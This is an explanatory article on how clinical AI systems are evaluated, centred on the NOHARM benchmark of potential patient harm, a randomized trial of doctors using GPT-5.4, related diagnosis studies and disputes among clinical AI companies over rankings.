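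Rodman's public statements vary in strength. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, he said the study definitively showed that reasoning models can diagnose at the highest levels of human performance. That claim is close to the preprint's "superhuman," and a comparison with two internists is not enough to establish it.

Rodman gave a more careful reading, which fits the evidence better, in a June 2026 interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He described the study as a check that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data and isn't just a product of written test cases. He added that this does not mean deploying a model would improve care. He considers models poor at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining the patient,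 calling other people and investigating. He thinks their most obvious use is to check doctors' work and warn those who may be heading in the wrong direction.

Manrai told NPR that the findings do not support replacing doctors, "despite what some companies are likely to say." David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who was not involved in the work, thought the technology was possibly ready for use. The open question for him was how to introduce it in ways that improve care.

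Another concern, Brodeur told *Fortune*, is that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can do more harm than good. The study's scores would mostly not reflect this. Graders judged only 1.5% of the model's testing plans for the case conferences unhelpful, but they were checking whether a plan would help find the diagnosis, not whether every test in it was worth doing.

The model was also old by the time the paper came out. It was released in late 2024, which Thomas Buckley, one of the paper's two first authors, called "ancient history" in machine learning, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study*. Newer models would probably score higher, but that would not answer Reich's question.

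### A study with patients in primary care

Rodman also helped lead a study in which patients talked to an AI before seeing a doctor. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's medical chatbot built on its Gemini models, at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice. Rodman is listed under both Google Research and the hospital, while Chen and Goh are not authors. One hundred patients described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit, while a physician watched each chat and could stop it. None of the chats met the criteria for stopping, although with only 100 chats the true rate could still be around 3%. For the 98 patients who attended their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases, and its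 first choice was right in 56%. Blinded evaluators rated AMIE's lists about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had received AMIE's transcript and list before the visit, so this was not a comparison with clinicians working alone. The study also had no group of patients who skipped the chat, so it could show that supervised chats are feasible but not that they improve care.

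## Measuring potential harm from AI medical advice, 2025–2026

*The State of Clinical AI*, the January 2026 survey that Rodman, Chen, Goh and Peter Brodeur led for ARISE, showed that researchers rarely test medical AI on anything like medical practice. It cites a review of more than 500 studies, of which only about 5% used real patient data. Handler adds that very few of those studies measured whether a model recognized uncertainty. The survey also covers an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers." The medical reasoning stayed the same, but the accuracy of leading models dropped sharply, in some cases by more than a third.

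The network was already working on its own test, NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), a benchmark of how often and how badly AI advice could harm a patient. Its cases come from real requests to specialists, and bad advice lowers the score, unlike in the management trial. Wu and colleagues posted the first version in December 2025 and had revised it heavily by July 2026.

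### How NOHARM works

The cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the chart. The researchers started with 16,399 of these, kept the recent ones that had a reply, and picked out 149 candidates. Specialists reviewed each candidate, and any one of them could reject it. The final set has 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. The team altered details to protect patients' identities and made minor changes to 61% of the cases, such as adding missing information. The finished cases are tidier than the original requests but still much closer to practice than exam questions are.

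Physicians also chose small alterations to the 100 cases, producing 1,000 variants that test whether a system still gives good advice when the wording or a detail changes. Scores fell even after slight changes, and weaker models lost a larger share of their scores. Because the variants rework the same 100 cases, the 1,100 tasks provide much less information than 1,100 separate patients would.

Next, the team listed what a doctor might plausibly do in each case. They asked eight LLMs for good and bad recommendations. They then merged duplicates and checked the list by hand, which reduced 17,278 suggestions to 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action on a nine-point scale. They judged whether its benefits outweighed its harms, and how serious the harm could be if a doctor got it wrong.

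An error is either an *error of omission*, failing to recommend something the patient needs, or an *error of commission*, recommending something that should not be done. The physicians considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost, so a system is penalized little for ordering many expensive but harmless tests.

The AI system reads the case and writes a management plan in ordinary prose. Several LLMs then grade the plan against the list of rated actions, counting advice as omitted if the plan only implies it. Wu and colleagues checked this automated grading against grading by doctors.

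### A worked example

The main score weights each action by the harm at stake: 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Take an invented case. A 75-year-old woman has a new headache, pain in her jaw when she chews and a brief loss of vision. These suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness within days. Suppose that the experts list three needed actions:

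- start steroids today (severe harm if omitted, 24 points)
- arrange a biopsy of the artery at her temple (moderate, 8 points)
- advise her to take calcium and vitamin D, because steroids weaken bones (mild, 1 point)

An AI system recommends the biopsy and the supplements but omits the steroids. It also recommends a blood test the patient does not need, which the experts rated as a mild harm.

*Recall* is the share of the needed care that the plan includes. The plan earns 9 of 33 points, or 27%. *Precision* is the share of the plan that is appropriate. It has 9 points of good advice and 1 point of bad, so its precision is 9/10, or 90%. The *F1 score* combines the two, and stays low if either is low:

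F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.90 × 0.27 / (0.90 + 0.27) ≈ 0.42

Without the weights, the plan would have two of the three needed actions and one mistake, giving it an F1 of 0.67, which looks respectable. If the system had included the steroids and omitted the supplements instead, its weighted score would be 0.97.

Most doctors would understand a plan to "treat for giant cell arteritis" to mean giving steroids, but the strict grader might still record a severe omission because the plan doesn't name them.

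Longer plans tend to have better recall, so Wu and colleagues added a penalty for length.

### How the systems scored

The July version covers 20 general LLMs and four clinical AI tools, which are products for doctors that search medical sources and base their answers on them. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained at least one error with the potential for severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

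These percentages are rubric scores, not rates of injury. No patient received the advice. In practice, the doctor who asked might already have started the steroids, or a colleague might notice they were missing, and some patients would escape harm anyway.

For comparison, the researchers also scored a plan that reassured every patient and did nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI system. In the other 63%, doing nothing carried no risk that the experts rated as severe. The worst AI system made severe errors in 24.6% of cases, about two thirds of the rate for doing nothing.

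The clinical AI tools did clearly better than the general models. Palmer (2026), in the STAT article *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, gives ranges of 2.9% to 5.4% for the four clinical tools and 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The LLMs that suggested the possible actions were all general models, which if anything should have given general models an advantage.

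An intermediate version of the paper, which covered 28 LLMs, compared NOHARM with tests of medical knowledge and general intelligence. Those tests typically accounted for 53% of the variation in severe error rates across all the models, but only 9% among the better half. Wu and colleagues conclude that other benchmarks are little help in identifying which of the best models is safest. That is probably right, though correlations usually shrink when the comparison is limited to models with similar scores.

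The researchers also tried having AI models review one another's advice. This helped only when a strong model did the final review. Teams of models from different companies did better than models from a single company reviewing their own work, perhaps because different companies' models make different mistakes.

### Changes since the December version

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
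| AI systems | 31 | 24 |
| Tasks | 100 | 1,100 |
| Main score | combination of safety, completeness and restraint | severity-weighted F1 |
| Highest rate of potential severe harm | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| Severe errors that were omissions | 76.6% | over 80% |
| Doctors for comparison | 10, on 30 of the cases | 101, on all 100 cases |

The rise from 22.2% to 24.6% doesn't mean that AI advice became more dangerous, because the systems, tasks and scoring all changed.

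The December figures still circulate, sometimes with errors. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) ranked the systems by "accuracy", which was probably the combined score, and at one point gave the worst system's rate as if it applied to all of them. It also said that teams of models achieved safety scores up to six times higher than single models. Wu and colleagues had made a much smaller claim, that teams had 5.9 times the odds of a safety score in the top quarter.

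### Doctors with GPT-5.4

The July version also includes a randomized trial, the network's largest so far by number of doctors. The 101 participants were fully qualified generalists from academic and community medicine across the United States. Each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, two under each of three conditions:

- conventional resources, with no AI
- a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest model at the time
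- any resource they liked, including other chatbots and clinical AI tools

This is a *crossover* design, in which every doctor works under every condition and so serves as their own comparison. A doctor who always writes short plans, for example, does so with and without AI. The researchers varied the order of the conditions so that practice or fatigue would not favor any one condition.

Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, a statistically significant difference (P < 0.001). But Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as small compared with the gap between unaided doctors and the best AI systems. Even with AI, the doctors scored below many systems used alone.

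Some doctors hardly used the AI they had been given. Those who used it did better than those who didn't, and the difference was larger than the one between the assigned conditions. This larger difference is weaker evidence because the doctors chose whether to use the AI. Those who used it exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it, and sending more messages was not associated with better plans.

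The researchers then read the chats to look for important actions that GPT-5.4 had recommended but the doctor had left out, and found many. Rodman had explained the diagnosis trial by saying that doctors dismissed the chatbot when it disagreed with them. That explanation still needed a test, and this analysis comes close to one.

This does not fully confirm his view, because an action missing from the final plan could mean that the doctor considered the advice and rejected it, skimmed a long reply, or thought the step too obvious to write down. Compared with the AI, doctors made relatively more errors in counseling, which includes telling patients when to come back, and relatively fewer in diagnosis. Many doctors counsel patients in person without recording it in a note to a colleague, so the test may understate what they would have done.

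Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans, the combined plans would have been better than both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's advice in those chats. The doctors must therefore have contributed good ideas that the model had missed. The calculation assumes that doctors accept every recommendation, which would be unwise with a less reliable model. *The State of Clinical AI* covers studies in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice and did worse than they would have without it.

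### How the companies responded

Researchers can easily test a general LLM because its maker sells access through an API, which lets a program send in hundreds of questions automatically. Makers of clinical AI tools usually don't offer one. For the December version, Wu and colleagues approached seven companies, and only AMBOSS and Glass Health had an API available and agreed to take part.

The researchers resorted to typing 100 questions into the other major tools by hand, and sent each company its own results. They also published sample cases, the grading rubric and their code. Chen told Palmer this was to show the companies that "we're not trying to trick or catch anybody." OpenEvidence and Doximity then gave them access. The paper still does not include UpToDate's Expert AI. UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer Health, told Palmer that it evaluates such requests carefully because research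 approaches vary so much.

With this sequence, companies that had seen their results and the rubric could have adjusted their products before the final test. Palmer reports no sign that any did, but a surprise test would have avoided this risk.

None of the differences among the four clinical tools was statistically significant, and the best and worst were 2.5 percentage points apart. Two days after the July version appeared, Mullie (2026) nevertheless announced on Doximity's blog, in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, that the company's product had outperformed OpenEvidence's. A nearly identical post, Phull (2026), *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, omits OpenEvidence but keeps the claim about general models, which the results do support. Mullie also credits Doximity's system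 of physician review, but NOHARM compared whole products, so it can't show which feature made one safer.

AMBOSS advertised "ranking first in an independent safety benchmark," as it had done with the December results in its *AI Mode*. According to Palmer, OpenEvidence advertised that doctors in the trial chose it more often than any other LLM when they could use whatever they liked, while none chose Doximity, but popularity with 101 doctors doesn't measure safety. Palmer puts OpenEvidence's valuation at $12 billion and Doximity's at nearly $4 billion, and the two companies have been fighting in court. Chen told Palmer that the contest between company A and company B was "just not the point."

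Any developer can apply to have a system tested for ARISE's public leaderboard, the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*. The developer supplies an API, the researchers run the cases through it automatically, and someone reviews the results before publication. A full run costs roughly $125 to $400 for a large model. In May 2026, NOHARM was the only benchmark in use, and ARISE listed a second one, the Script Concordance Test, as coming soon.

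### Why other studies disagreed

In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* with the opposite result to the July version. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI did worse than general models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Three days later, Palmer reports, OpenEvidence contacted another group of researchers and proposed a new comparison. Less than two weeks after that, Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues posted a preprint in which OpenEvidence did better than three general models.

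| Study | Questions | Clinical tools compared with general models |
|---|---|---|
| NYU | 500 multiple-choice questions, 500 from an OpenAI benchmark, 100 asked by NYU doctors | worse |
| Feng and colleagues | more than 600 asked by OpenEvidence users, supplied by the company | better (OpenEvidence only) |
| NOHARM, July version | 100 requests to specialists and 1,000 variants | better |

Critics have pointed to a weakness in each study. Most of the NYU questions were public, so general models might have learned the answers in training. The 100 questions from NYU doctors were private, which avoids this problem, but OpenEvidence objected that the researchers had not explained how they chose them. It also complained that NYU doctors were developing a clinical LLM of their own. The Feng study used questions from OpenEvidence, whose product came out best. Even if OpenEvidence did not pick questions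 that favored its product, its users probably ask the kinds of questions that the product handles well.

Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, raised another objection to the OpenAI benchmark. LLMs grade the answers, and he said they tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. NOHARM also uses LLM judges, but it uses several and gives them a list of actions rated by doctors.

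The results may not conflict. Feng suggested that the choice of questions and the scoring could explain the difference, and Eric Oermann, who led the NYU study, said that its doctors' questions were short while those in Feng's study were far longer. NOHARM, by contrast, requires a complete plan for a complicated patient and penalizes omissions. A tool could do best on NOHARM and still give a mediocre answer to a quick question about a drug dose. Together, the three studies do not support a general claim that either clinical tools or general models are better.

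### How independent is the network?

Goh told Palmer that only "nonaffiliated" researchers like those at ARISE are able to say that these products can cause harm, because the companies have too much at stake. But Rodman, one of NOHARM's senior authors, discloses consulting as a visiting researcher for Google DeepMind, and Google's models are among those NOHARM tests.

"Nonaffiliated" is fair in the sense that the network doesn't sell the products it tests. In the December version, Wu and colleagues also stated that they paid for all their use of the models and took no financial support from any organization whose model they tested. That statement covers the study's funding but not its authors' outside work, and "nonaffiliated" does not mean free of ties to the AI industry.

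Rodman's consulting is not evidence that anyone skewed the results. Google's general models were in the group that did worse than the clinical tools, which would be an unlikely result if the study were biased in Google's favor. But the choice of cases, weights and systems can unintentionally affect a ranking, so the published rubric and code are a better safeguard than the authors' description of themselves.

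### What benchmarks are worth

Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of OpenEvidence, told Palmer that benchmarks don't matter much to doctors and that "academics like talking about them." He would rather compare readmissions, medical errors, malpractice claims and deaths at health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Goh thought such a study was possible but difficult, because those health systems would differ in many other ways. For example, a hospital that buys an expensive AI tool may also have more nurses.

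Goh accepts the criticism that different benchmarks test different things, and says this is why the group is building several. Chen says that they "don't want to be the benchmark people" and that benchmarks are not the final answer. Randomized trials that follow patients give better evidence, but in his view "the technology moves faster than RCTs can finish." A benchmark can at least give an early signal about a new model while doctors are still using it.

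In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) describe NOHARM's reliance on physicians as an obstacle to testing at scale, and propose a panel of five LLMs that score answers for harm without an expert rubric. The criticism is only half right, because once physicians have rated the actions for a case, NOHARM's automated judges can grade any number of new models on it. The need for physicians does limit adding new cases and updating old ones when medical practice changes.
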